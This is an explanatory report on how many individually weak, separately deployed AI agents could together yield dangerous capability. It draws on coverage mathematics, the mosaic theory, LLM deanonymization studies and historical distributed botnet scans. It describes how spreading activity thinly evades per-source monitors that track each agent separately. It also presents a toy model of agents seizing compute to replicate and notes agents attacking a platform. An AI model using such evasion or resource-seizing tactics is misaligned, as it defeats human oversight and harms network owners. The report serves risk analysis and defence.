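# Dangerous capability from many separately deployed, individually weak agents

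## What it means for many weak agents to add up

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions towards a goal, such as running software, opening web pages and sending messages, and responds to the results. Developers mostly judge how dangerous an agent is by testing one copy of one model. If that copy cannot carry out an attack on a computer network, for example, they treat the model as safe in that respect. This result doesn't settle whether thousands of copies working for different people and purposes are also safe. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, that many small agents which split up a task and recombine the results "can undermine the common assumption that individual agents with restricted capabilities are safe".

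The harmful tasks at issue are mostly preparatory. Scanning means sending probes to many network addresses to learn which machines and services respond. Reconnaissance means collecting information about a target before attacking it. Both tasks, like gathering scattered public information, split easily into small, repetitive pieces, so the number of agents could matter even if each one is weak.

### Agents, operators and weakness

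The word "agent" covers programs ranging from simple malware to AI models with tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy (the ability to act directly on an environment), goal complexity and generality. Malware that only probes addresses on command would rate low on all four. Each property describes a single agent, so none of them measures how many agents there are.

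An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and gives it its task. Counting agents is complicated because many AI systems start subagents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts a controller and its internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system, so a company with a thousand subagents under one coordinating program may have only one agent. Agents are independently deployed when separate operators run them with no common instruction and no planned communication. Two strangers who rent the same model from the same company still count as separate operators, though their agents will have much in common.

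A weak agent is one that cannot complete the harmful task in question when tested alone, so weakness is relative to a task. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Horizons are fairly similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating it. Harmful work also varies in the ability it requires. Probing a network address and recording the response takes hardly any. Working out which of ten thousand responses offers a way into a hospital's records takes a great deal, and an agent that cannot do this may still be able to scan the addresses.

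Whether an agent counts as weak also depends on how it is tested. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one recent model's horizon on narrow hacking exercises (at 80% success) rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when testers raised its budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. An agent may therefore be judged weak mainly because its token budget was small, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability. A token budget can also be used for one long attempt or split among several short ones in parallel. Because a hundred agents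 usually use far more tokens in total than one, some of the apparent advantage of having many agents may come from the extra tokens.

Aggregate capability is what a population of agents can accomplish together, whether or not any member could do it alone. This is broader than emergence, a term Hammond and colleagues use only for behaviour that a group shows and none of its parts does, as when termites build a mound that no single termite could. In early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among agents built on large language models. Aggregate capability does not require collective agency. A thousand programs that each scan a different thousandth of a network can together scan all of it.

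### Four arrangements

The evidence on many weak agents comes from quite different situations, and the main difference is who directs the agents.

| Arrangement | Who directs the agents | What ties them together |
|---|---|---|
| One controller with many machines | One attacker who commands compromised computers, as in a botnet | The controller's commands |
| One operator with many AI agents | A person, group or company that starts them all | A common task, and often a shared place for results |
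| One user drawing on several providers' models | One person who sends different parts of a job to different companies' models | The user, who alone sees the whole |
| Many operators with no common plan | Separate people or organisations, each with a purpose of their own | Nothing that anyone planned |

The strict case requires many operators with no common plan. In every other case, one person or group chooses the goal, divides the work and collects the results, so some of the capability is theirs rather than the agents'. This is true even when the models come from rival companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that testing models one at a time is inadequate, because a user can misuse several together even when each is safe alone. This is an important result about testing, but it involves a user with a plan. The low-skilled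 attacker described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls*, who used several commercial AI services in early 2026, also had a plan.

Some cases are borderline. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), imagine self-interested agents trading with one another, much as people do in financial markets, until the market as a whole can do things that no participant can. Nobody is in charge of such a market, but the agents need channels to find and pay each other. Without communication, they write, even highly specialised agents "would remain isolated systems". Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a case that is borderline for the opposite reason. The OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had a single operator, but it had not planned for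 them to communicate at all.

### Coverage, and the limit that correlated failure sets

Coverage is the gain from many agents each trying a different part of a task or making a separate attempt. The term comes from research on asking a model the same question many times. In that research, it means the fraction of problems that at least one attempt solves, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains.

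Suppose each agent succeeds with probability q, and that one agent's luck has no bearing on another's. A single agent fails with probability 1 − q, and all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.01 and n = 300, the chance that every agent fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. A tester who ran this agent ten times would see no successes about 90% of the time, and would then reasonably call it weak.

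The same arithmetic describes agents that divide a task without agreeing on how. If a network has 100 parts and 300 agents each pick one at random, they will reach about 95 of the parts on average. One operator could reach all 100 with 100 agents by assigning each a different part. Working without a plan therefore takes about three times as many agents, which is no great obstacle when agents are cheap. Gathering the results is a bigger problem if the harm requires a finished map of the network, because each agent has only a fragment and somebody has to collect them. Nobody needs to collect anything when one success is itself the harm, as with a single break-in.

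The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is a bad assumption for copies of one model. Copies share their training, so they tend to fail on the same cases, which is called correlated failure. Suppose that in half of all cases every copy fails, and in the other half each attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but 300 copies now succeed almost always in the easier half and never in the harder half. Their overall success rate is just under 50% instead of 95%, and adding more copies, even millions, would not raise it above 50%.

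*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the general result that as the number of attempts n grows, coverage approaches 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of cases the model never solves. Applying the textbook formula to the average success rate gives only an upper bound on coverage. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a minimal example. If a model always solves half the queries and never solves the rest, two attempts at each query still solve only half of them, whereas the formula would predict three quarters.

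"Never" here means a success rate of exactly zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) distinguishes a true ceiling, where some cases have that rate, from cases that are merely very hard. If one attempt in a million succeeds, about three million attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, so the barrier is the cost of running them, which falls over time. A test of limited size is generally not enough to distinguish the two situations. Measuring how strongly pairs of attempts correlate does not help much either. The same paper constructs two populations with the same average success rate (10%) and pairwise correlation (0.1), but coverage climbs towards 100% in one and stops at about 53% in the other.

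Different models fail in different places to some extent, but their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, although leaked answers in the training data may account for part of the correlation.

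The share of tasks that at least one agent can solve can still be fairly high. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, which is more than twice what the pairwise correlations predicted, but at least one model solved each of the remaining 95% or so. Those are examination questions with known answers, and the corresponding figure for harmful tasks could be very different. In the strict case, having separate operators does not guarantee that agents fail independently. If most operators rent the same few models, thousands of agents may have only a handful of distinct ways to succeed.

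### Pooling

Agents can get past such a ceiling by pooling (combining partial results or building on each other's findings). The coverage formula describes repeated attempts by a fixed procedure, but when one agent's discovery changes what the next agent tries, the success rate on a hard case can change.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, measured the difference on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, using a model well behind the current best. On one game, none of 64 agents working alone succeeded, while teams of five that shared a log of findings solved it in 65% of trials. The solo success rate may not be zero, but zero successes in 64 attempts makes a rate above about 5% unlikely. Even at 5%, at least one of five independent agents would succeed less than a quarter of the time, so coverage cannot account for the teams' 65%.

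Pooling depends on conditions that coverage does not need. Park and colleagues tested agents on computer tasks where they had no reliable way to rank their half-finished solutions, and found that communicating pairs did no better than two separate attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that beyond a certain team size, adding members is worse than adding another team. The teams in these experiments also had a common task and a shared workspace, so they represent one operator running many AI agents and are poor evidence about separately deployed agents.

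The importance of pooling is clearest in a model by Crawley and Tanaka, in which agents seize computing resources to run more agents. Each of N units succeeds with probability q in a given period, a success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of the units is lost. The population then changes at a rate proportional to N(κq − μ), so it grows only if q exceeds μ/κ, whatever the size of N. If a success adds two units and a tenth of the population is lost each period, the success rate must exceed 5% for the population to grow. At 4%, it shrinks whether it starts with ten units or a million. If the units instead make one joint attempt, p(N) replaces q. This probability can rise with the size of the group, so there may be a critical size above which a population of the same weak units grows. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast.

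### Activity spread thinly

Third, spreading activity across many agents makes it harder to detect, even though it gives the agents no new abilities. Many detection systems flag a source only when its own activity exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is T actions a day, n sources that each stay below it can together carry out nearly n × T actions a day without being flagged. The same gap exists for AI services, since Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that all the current monitoring schemes he knows of follow each agent's record separately. He adds that working in parallel lets an attacker do more before defenders respond.

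A single attacker has to arrange this deliberately, but it happens without planning when there are many separate operators, because each runs only a small share of the total and has no reason to run more.

### Capability without intent or coordination

Aggregate capability is what a population of agents could accomplish. A population can have this capability without intent, meaning that someone is aiming at the outcome, or coordination, meaning that the agents adjust to one another. Suppose several hundred firms each send out an agent to catalogue the internet-facing machines in their own line of business. Together, the agents may record most of what an attacker would want to know about an entire country, even though no firm wanted such a record and no agent knew about the others.

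Harm can occur without intent. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would not spread misinformation on their own but together produce a cascade that amplifies a false belief. According to the theoretical model in *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), an operator can shift a whole population into coordinated behaviour just by improving how messages travel between agents. The agents themselves do not change, so testing each one separately would not detect the shift.

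The shared training that limits coverage also makes many copies more likely to respond alike to the same situation. Anderson expects that when something in its surroundings causes one copy to misbehave, others in those surroundings will often misbehave too. If a thousand agents turn to the same target within the same hour, they may have a common controller, or they may only share a model and have come across the same web page.

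## Sensitive information assembled from harmless pieces, 1980s to 2026

Long before anyone built AI agents, governments had to deal with harmless pieces of information that become sensitive when combined. An official reviewing a document for secrecy normally asks whether releasing it would damage national security. This is hard to judge from the document alone, because a reader may combine it with others, and the official doesn't know which others the reader has.

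### Classification by compilation

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal separately. The collection must also meet the usual test for secrecy, that disclosing the relationship could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The previous order, number 13292, had the same wording, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the US Navy told its officials to pay more attention to compilations. An order from 1982 was vaguer and referred to damage that information could do "either by itself or in the context of other information".

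These rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. An agency can keep its own list secret, but it cannot use them to stop a stranger from compiling the same list from published items. Some specialists therefore rejected the idea altogether. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified", so if the whole had to be secret, some of the pieces had to be secret too. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which first appeared in 1992 in a periodical for classification managers, defends this position. It argues that an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. If a compilation does reveal a secret, somebody probably cleared one of the items by mistake.

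The sum is unconvincing because it assumes that the damage done by a set equals the damage done by its members, which is the point in dispute. The practical objections are stronger. The chapter cites a hypothetical case in which the location of a single missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 together are classified. Nobody can say whether a list of 23 is secret, or a list of 498. Any cut-off would also have the weakness of a per-source threshold, because with a limit of 49 locations per person, eleven people could collect all 500 between them.

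This weakness came up in a court case over US Army records. A newspaper reporter asked the Army for its ratings of the resources of all 168 of its major combat units. Army regulations described a single unit's ratings as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The trial court ordered their release and remarked that different people could ask for the units one by one. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982) reports that an appeals court sided with the Army in 1982. But right after its first refusal, the Army had changed its regulations to make each unit's ratings confidential, as the Atomic Energy Commission's approach would have required from the start.

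Nobody sent the separate requests, so the Army's claim that it would have spotted them remains untested. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, has since raised the same worry about AI in a thesis described in HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*. She points out that people who request government records don't have to say why, and that AI can combine the contents of many separate releases.

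### The mosaic argument in court

Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic argument, after the way small tiles make up a picture. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985). A lawyer and a doctor had asked for the names of the people and institutions that took part in MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour that ran from 1953 to 1966. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers had participated. The CIA named the 59 institutions that agreed to be named, and withheld the names of the other 21 and all the individual researchers.

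The Court allowed the CIA to withhold both. A university's name is not secret, but someone who knew the field could often identify the researchers after learning where the research took place. The CIA's director could therefore withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it might help an observer identify a source. The justices also wrote that courts owe the director great deference because he knows the whole picture and judges do not, and that even explaining a refusal could reveal something to a foreign intelligence service.

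Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the majority had given the CIA far too much discretion. The agency could have relied on a different exemption, for properly classified documents, under which judges check whether the classification is correct. Marshall objected that the Court was rewarding the agency for choosing not to use that exemption.

David Pozen developed the best-known criticism in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepts that the theory is essentially valid, since items of little use alone can matter a good deal in combination, but he objects to how agencies and courts apply it. An agency that withholds a harmless-looking item need not show which other items an enemy has, or what the enemy would learn from the combination, so a judge has no way to find the claim false. Almost any fact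 could be part of some mosaic, so the argument could justify withholding nearly everything. Pozen wants judges to examine such claims more closely. Jaffer similarly argues in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that governments usually offer it as an argument for doing something.

Defenders reply that the danger is real and that outsiders are badly placed to judge it. Sales (2007), in *Secrecy and National Security Investigations*, traces the idea to George Washington, who wrote in 1778 that trifling things, joined to more serious ones, "may lead to very valuable conclusions". On this view, a trained analyst sees significance that a judge would miss. Sales still proposes that the government should normally have to show why it needs secrecy in each case when it orders companies not to reveal an investigation. He also describes how secrecy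 stops government agencies from combining what they know. In early 2001, the CIA did not tell the FBI that a man with suspected links to the bombing of the USS Cole had an American visa. Months later, he helped hijack one of the September 11 planes.

Both sides agree that mosaics exist but disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Evidence on how often harmless releases add up to something harmful would help, and the FBI once tried to produce some. Senior Circuit Judge Williams recounts that the bureau's director, William Webster, published an article in 1982 describing a test called "Operation Mosaic". A later request for the FBI's records on the subject led to a court case. The D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) found that the bureau had not adequately explained its response, which listed various files as irrelevant or destroyed. Meanwhile, courts have continued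 to accept the mosaic argument. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ACLU v. CIA* (2022), a summary of a more recent appeal, reports that the judges again compared minor details of intelligence to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle and rejected a lower court's view that the information was too old to be secret.

The reasoning can also work against the government. Just Security describes opinions in which Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of a mosaic approach to surveillance, which considers how long the police watched someone and how much information they gathered.

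### Aggregation and inference in databases

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in the 1980s, when they designed multilevel databases for military use. These databases hold records at several levels of secrecy and show each user only the records their clearance permits. If s(x) is the secrecy level of a record x and c is a user's clearance, the system releases x whenever s(x) ≤ c.

The aggregation problem arises when a set of records is more sensitive than any record in it. A user can make k permitted requests, each for a record at or below level c, and obtain a set above c. The 500 silos are an example. In the inference problem, a secret fact follows, logically or very probably, from records the user is allowed to see and what the user already knows. The fact need not appear in any of those records, just as a university's name doesn't contain a researcher's name.

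Suppose an office keeps three records that every employee may look up. The room calendar shows that Priya has booked the canteen for Friday at four. The bakery account shows that she has ordered a cake for thirty. The staff list shows that Daniel's birthday is on Friday. Any one of these records reveals little, and any two leave much doubt, but somebody who reads all three will guess that Daniel is getting a surprise party.

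A system that judges each request separately releases all three records, because each is harmless on its own. The office could close one of them to everybody, but then people who need a room can't see when the canteen is free. Or the system could remember what each employee has looked up, and refuse the third record to anyone who has seen the other two. This stops an employee working alone, but not three colleagues who look up one record each and compare notes, or Daniel, who knows his own birthday and needs only two look-ups.

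Keeping a single history for the whole office would close that gap, but it would have serious drawbacks. The system would refuse the third record to whoever asked last, even if the three employees had never met and wanted the records for different reasons. The office would have to identify the sensitive combinations in advance, and 1,000 records contain about 166 million sets of three. A refusal can also reveal information, because if Daniel is the only one who can't open the room calendar, he may wonder why.

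Three employees who never share information with each other are a small version of the strict case, in which separate operators have no common plan. All the pieces of information have left the system, but nobody knows about the party. How long the party stays secret depends on how hard it is to find the right pieces and see that they fit together.

### Identifying people from a few facts

Assembling sensitive personal information from harmless pieces turned out to be easier than most people assumed. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that 87% of Americans could be uniquely identified by postcode, date of birth and sex. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites her result as seminal. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 from 2000 census data and got 63%.

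A rough calculation shows why birth date, sex and postcode together can identify so many people, and why estimates can differ. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If a postcode area has 10,000 residents spread evenly over them, the chance that a given resident is the only one with their combination is about e^(−10,000/58,400), or 84%. With 30,000 residents, it is about 60%. None of the three facts alone would come close to identifying a resident of an area that size.

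Even when a set of facts fits only one person, identifying that person requires a second source that links the same facts to a name. Finding one used to take neatly structured data or hours of work by a skilled investigator, and people who wrote online under a pseudonym relied on not being worth that effort. Lermen and colleagues set out to measure how far AI models have changed this.

They first took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. In nearly all the other cases it declined to answer. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These users were easier to identify than most people because they had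 never tried to hide who they were.

A smaller test used people whose names really had been withheld. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. On 33 of them, the agent offered 11 names and refused or gave no name in the other 22 cases. Lermen and colleagues judged 9 of the names to be right, but had no answer key and could not be certain. Another researcher, Li, had earlier identified 6 scientists out of 24 by giving the model a series of requests that each looked harmless. The later agent apparently identified its 9 even though it received the whole task at once.

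The largest test across different sites matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its reported matches were correct, the system found the right account for 45.1% of the people, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. A plain search for similar profiles found only 4.4% at the same setting, and the rest required a strong reasoning model to weigh the candidates. Weak agents may therefore be good enough to gather the text, but identifying the person from it still depends on a capable model.

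Error rates may be higher in real use, because every person in this test had a matching account and the system never had to recognise that there was nobody to find. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a reported match is more likely to be wrong when few of the people sought have a matching account. With 90% of reported matches correct, enlarging the pool of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced the share of people found only from 68.3% to 55.2%.

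Another of their experiments shows how pieces add up. They split each of 9,781 Reddit users' posts into two halves, according to which film forum each post appeared in, and tried to match the halves using only the films discussed. Again with 90% of matches correct, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In all of these experiments, one attacker collected the text from different sites and ran the whole analysis. If ten strangers each had only the text about one of the ten films, each would have roughly a 3% chance of identifying the person. Even if their luck were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be only about 27%, compared with 48% for a collector who has everything, and nobody would know which of them was right. The difference is a gain from pooling, though the comparison is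 loose because people who discuss more films also leave more text. Hidden-profile experiments, which give each AI agent only some of the facts, test pooling more directly, but one experimenter still sets up the group.

Lermen and colleagues argue that AI models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but make the work cheaper. For a few dollars, one person can now assemble harmless fragments that many people have already published for their own reasons, without having coordinated them.

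## Network scans shared among many machines, 2000 to 2013

Lermen and colleagues' attacker worked with text that people had already published, but finding out which of the world's computers run a particular program usually means contacting them one address at a time. This scanning is simple to automate and easy to divide among many machines. Researchers have spent more than twenty years trying to detect and measure groups of machines that scan together.

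### What a scan reveals and how detectors looked for one

Every computer that strangers can reach directly over the internet has a numerical address. The older address system, IPv4, is still widely used and has about 4.3 billion addresses, many with no machine attached. A scan probes addresses for a particular service, such as a web server or a remote login program. A machine that runs the service replies, and the reply often reveals which software it uses. Other addresses return a refusal or nothing. The scan produces a list of machines to examine more closely.

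A single probe looks much like any other connection attempt, so its content is rarely suspicious. Scans are easier to recognize by their volume. An employee's laptop contacts a modest number of machines, nearly all of which exist, whereas a scanner contacts thousands of addresses and finds no machine at most of them. Early detectors therefore used per-source thresholds, which take little computation and let an administrator block any source that exceeds the limit. The limit can't be very low, because ordinary users also mistype addresses and forget passwords.

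An attacker with many machines can spread the work among them so that no source reaches the detection limit. Javed and Paxson found in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (2013) that few researchers had tackled this problem. The earliest attempt they knew of was in 2000, when Staniford and colleagues grouped unusual network events that resembled one another. In 2009, Gates searched a list of known scanners for a subset whose targets together covered a network with little overlap, on the theory that an attacker would avoid repeating probes. Javed and Paxson point out that Gates's method works only if each scanner has already been identified individually, which spreading the work prevents. The method also cannot detect when an attack is under way.

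### The first botnet scans

Botnets are an obvious tool for a shared scan, but the early ones were crude. For *Towards Situational Awareness of Large-scale Botnet Probing Events*, Li, Goyal and colleagues recorded all traffic to 2,560 otherwise unused addresses at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory during 2006 and 2007. Software on half of the addresses imitated real services. They found 203 botnet scans, of which 30 only looked for weaknesses and most also tried to exploit them.

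These scans used few bots by later standards. Dainotti, King and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of a “/0” Stealth Scan from a Botnet*, put their populations at between 200 and 3,700 bots, although a 2005 study had seen up to 26,000. Most also wasted probes, because in about 80% of the 203 scans each bot picked addresses at random from the range its controller had named, regardless of what the others had tried. In a range of d addresses, each probe has a 1/d chance of reaching a given address, so the coverage formula applies with q = 1/d. With as many probes as addresses, the bots reach about 63% of the range, and about 37% of the probes go to addresses already tried.

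Li and colleagues also tested 163 of the scans for signs that the bots avoided each other's targets. They found none, although the test did detect a coordinated scan they had simulated. The bots' code may explain this. Four of the five malware families they read used random scanning, and Dainotti and colleagues cite another inspection of four botnets' code that found no efficient way to divide up a range of addresses. Random scanning wastes effort on repeated addresses, but it has advantages for a controller. The bots need no messages after the first command, and if some go offline, others will probably cover the same addresses.

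A botnet could carry out a large scan with almost no coordination among its members, because each bot needed to know only which range to try. In that respect the bots behaved rather like separately deployed agents, but a single controller had chosen the range and when to start.

### The Sality scan of February 2011

Five years later, a much larger botnet did divide a scan among its machines. Its malware, Sality, ran mostly on Windows computers. The botnet scanned for servers that handle telephone calls over the internet. Dainotti and colleagues observed the scan through a network telescope at the University of California, San Diego. A network telescope is a large block of addresses with no machines behind them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so any traffic they receive comes from a scan, an attack, a misconfiguration or a side effect of one of these. The San Diego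 telescope covers about 16.8 million addresses, or one in every 256 IPv4 addresses.

Between 31 January and 12 February 2011, the telescope received 20,255,721 probes from 2,954,108 source addresses. The probes reached 86.6% of the telescope's addresses. Each source contacted an average of only 6.85 of them, and more than a third of the sources sent only one probe. A few contacted far more addresses, up to 17,613. Data from two other monitoring projects showed matching traffic elsewhere, so the scan probably covered the entire IPv4 address space. If it probed the rest of that space at the same rate, it sent about 5 billion probes in total.

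Source addresses do not match machines one to one, because many home connections change address from time to time and several computers in one office may share an address. The security company Symantec estimated that Sality had about a million bots, which would mean that the average machine sent the telescope about 20 probes. But a per-source threshold applies to addresses, so the lower, per-address figure matters for detection.

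An ordinary network is much smaller than the telescope. A block of 256 neighbouring addresses, which a small organisation might have, received an average of 309 probes over the scan's roughly 282 hours, or about one an hour. The table scales the same average up to a larger network.

| Network | Addresses | Probes received in 12 days | Probes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small organisation | 256 | 309 | about 1 |
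| Large university | 65,536 | about 79,000 | about 280 |
| Network telescope | 16.8 million | 20.3 million | about 72,000 |

In the small organisation, nearly every probe would have come from a different source. A detector with a per-source threshold could have caught the scan only by raising an alarm at a single stray connection, and unrelated traffic would then have set off alarms all day. The large university would have had nearly the same problem, because most of its 280 probes an hour would also have come from sources that never contacted it again.

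Dainotti, King and Claffy, who ran the telescope, found the scan by accident. *Analysis of Internet-wide Probing using Darknets* (2012) explains that they were studying the Egyptian government's shutdown of the internet in early 2011 when they noticed more traffic from Egypt after the shutdown than before it. The scan had not stood out in the number of packets arriving per second, which always fluctuated a good deal, but the number of different sources per hour rose sharply. About 96,000 sources an hour were already contacting one popular service across the telescope, and Dainotti and colleagues thought that a similar scan aimed at such a service could go unnoticed even in the hourly source count, and suspected that other scans already had.

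The Egyptian shutdown also provided evidence that the bots were acting on instructions. Some machines in Egypt could still send traffic out but could not receive any. Those infected with a self-spreading worm kept probing other networks, while Sality's machines sent nothing until Egypt reconnected, presumably because they were waiting for instructions. An analysis of the malware confirmed that each bot requested targets from a central server and sent back any reply it received. When most of the command servers apparently failed for several days, the remaining servers took over the missing targets, and their bots kept scanning at the usual rate.

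The bots reached 86.6% of the telescope's addresses with 20.3 million probes. Had they chosen addresses at random, the same number of probes would have reached about 70%, and reaching 86.6% would have taken nearly 34 million. By this calculation, dividing the work reduced the number of probes needed by about 40%, which is useful but hardly decisive for somebody with a million stolen computers.

The scan did not need a million computers. Dainotti and colleagues mention an earlier academic census that covered the whole internet from two machines, and software published in 2013 could scan all of IPv4 in under 45 minutes. The bots added little to what their controller could find out, but they helped conceal the scan, since a census run from two machines is easy to notice and block. Later botnets such as Carna and Mirai ran on routers and cameras, so the members do not have to be conventional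 computers.

### What the scan obtained

A network telescope cannot show what a scan finds, because none of its addresses reply. *How Dangerous Is Internet Scanning?* (Raftopoulos, Glatz and colleagues, 2015) instead used records from ETH Zurich, a university with about 80,000 machines on its network. The records included five months of traffic summaries from before, during and after the scan, along with alerts from the university's intrusion detection system.

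The scan reached 77,158 of the university's machines, and 1,748 replied. Of those, 852 later set off alerts for attempted break-ins, and 142 showed lasting signs of infection. So about one in 540 of the machines scanned, or 8% of those that replied, was probably infected eventually. The detection system had raised a scanning alert for only 4% of the probes.

Raftopoulos and colleagues inferred the 142 infections from a persistent rise in several kinds of alert, such as contact with known botnet controllers and attempts to break into other machines, without inspecting all of the machines. They regard 142 as a lower bound because they required every kind of alert to rise. The count could also be too high, since intrusion alerts are notoriously unreliable, although they excluded the types that had proved worst in their earlier work.

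It is harder to say whether the scan caused the break-ins. Machines that reply to unknown senders are more exposed to attack than other machines, with or without this scan. But the timing suggests a connection. Alerts for attempted break-ins on the machines that replied rose from 122 per day before the scan to 842 during it and 931 afterwards, while the rest of the university saw no such increase. Many of the attacking addresses had never appeared in the records before.

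Only 17 of the 6,676 attacking addresses had also sent probes in the scan, and most of the attackers were in different countries from the scanners. Raftopoulos and colleagues conclude that somebody passed the list of responsive machines from the scanners to the attackers, though they could not see how. Attackers who found the same machines independently would leave a similar record. If the conclusion is right, the scanning machines contributed to break-ins that they never attempted, and testing whether one of them could break into a server would not have revealed its part in the attack.

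### Password guessing spread over many machines

Attackers can also divide password guessing among many machines. Administrators commonly log in to distant servers through a system called SSH, and any server that accepts SSH connections from the internet receives a constant stream of guesses. Per-source thresholds work well against a single machine that makes hundreds of guesses, but by October 2008 attackers were getting around them. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) described a server that had received 216 login attempts in 32 hours from 138 addresses. A university that submitted its own records had received 600 attempts from 184 addresses, 98 of which had also appeared at the first site. The two sites often received the same username at the same time from different machines, so a common source was apparently assigning the guesses.

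Password guessing spread across many machines is harder to detect than scanning, because legitimate users also fail to log in. Three failures followed by a success usually mean that someone has remembered their password, but they could also be the only visible trace of a break-in in which thousands of other machines were guessing too. A detector can't tell the two cases apart from those four attempts alone.

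Javed and Paxson therefore analyzed the whole site before the individual sources. They had login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from 2005 to 2012, covering more than 2,200 servers and nearly 13 million attempts. After removing the sources that a simple per-source threshold would catch, they divided the remaining password logins into consecutive groups of 100 and counted the failures in each.

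In normal times, an average of 7 logins in 100 failed. The standard deviation of this count was 4.2, but it would have been about 2.6 if every login had the same independent chance of failing. Failures come in clusters because some users make more mistakes than others, and somebody who has forgotten a password fails several times in a row. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of failure varies from group to group, because a simpler model would have flagged many harmless clusters as attacks.

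A single group with 17 failures proves little, but a run of such groups is suspicious. The detector therefore keeps a running total. If Yₙ is the number of failures in group n, the total becomes

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Yₙ − 12),

where 12 is the normal average of 7 plus a margin of 5. The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds 20. A typical group of 7 failures would lower the total by 5, so it normally stays near zero. If an attack adds 10 failures to every group, the total rises by 5 each time and passes 20 at the fifth group. By then the attackers have made about 50 guesses between them, and it makes no difference whether these came from one machine or from fifty.

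The method identifies who took part only after an alarm. It discards the alarm if removing the busiest source makes it go away, which happened about three quarters of the time. It then excludes anyone who has logged in successfully before under the same username or a very similar one. Javed and Paxson searched the remaining sources, partly by hand, for what they call "coordination glue", meaning that many sources had tried the same set of servers or the same usernames.

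The method raised 99 alarms for distributed attacks, 9 of which Javed and Paxson judged to be false. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns, some lasting for weeks, with 9,306 attacking machines in all. In one campaign in late 2009, 1,734 machines targeted just five servers, with each machine making fewer than six attempts an hour. Decoy servers in Norway recorded the same campaign, with similar busy and quiet periods. In another campaign, 88 machines tried six usernames that all belonged to real users at the laboratory, and these machines appeared at none of the other sites that Javed and Paxson checked. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory seems to have missed the first entirely.

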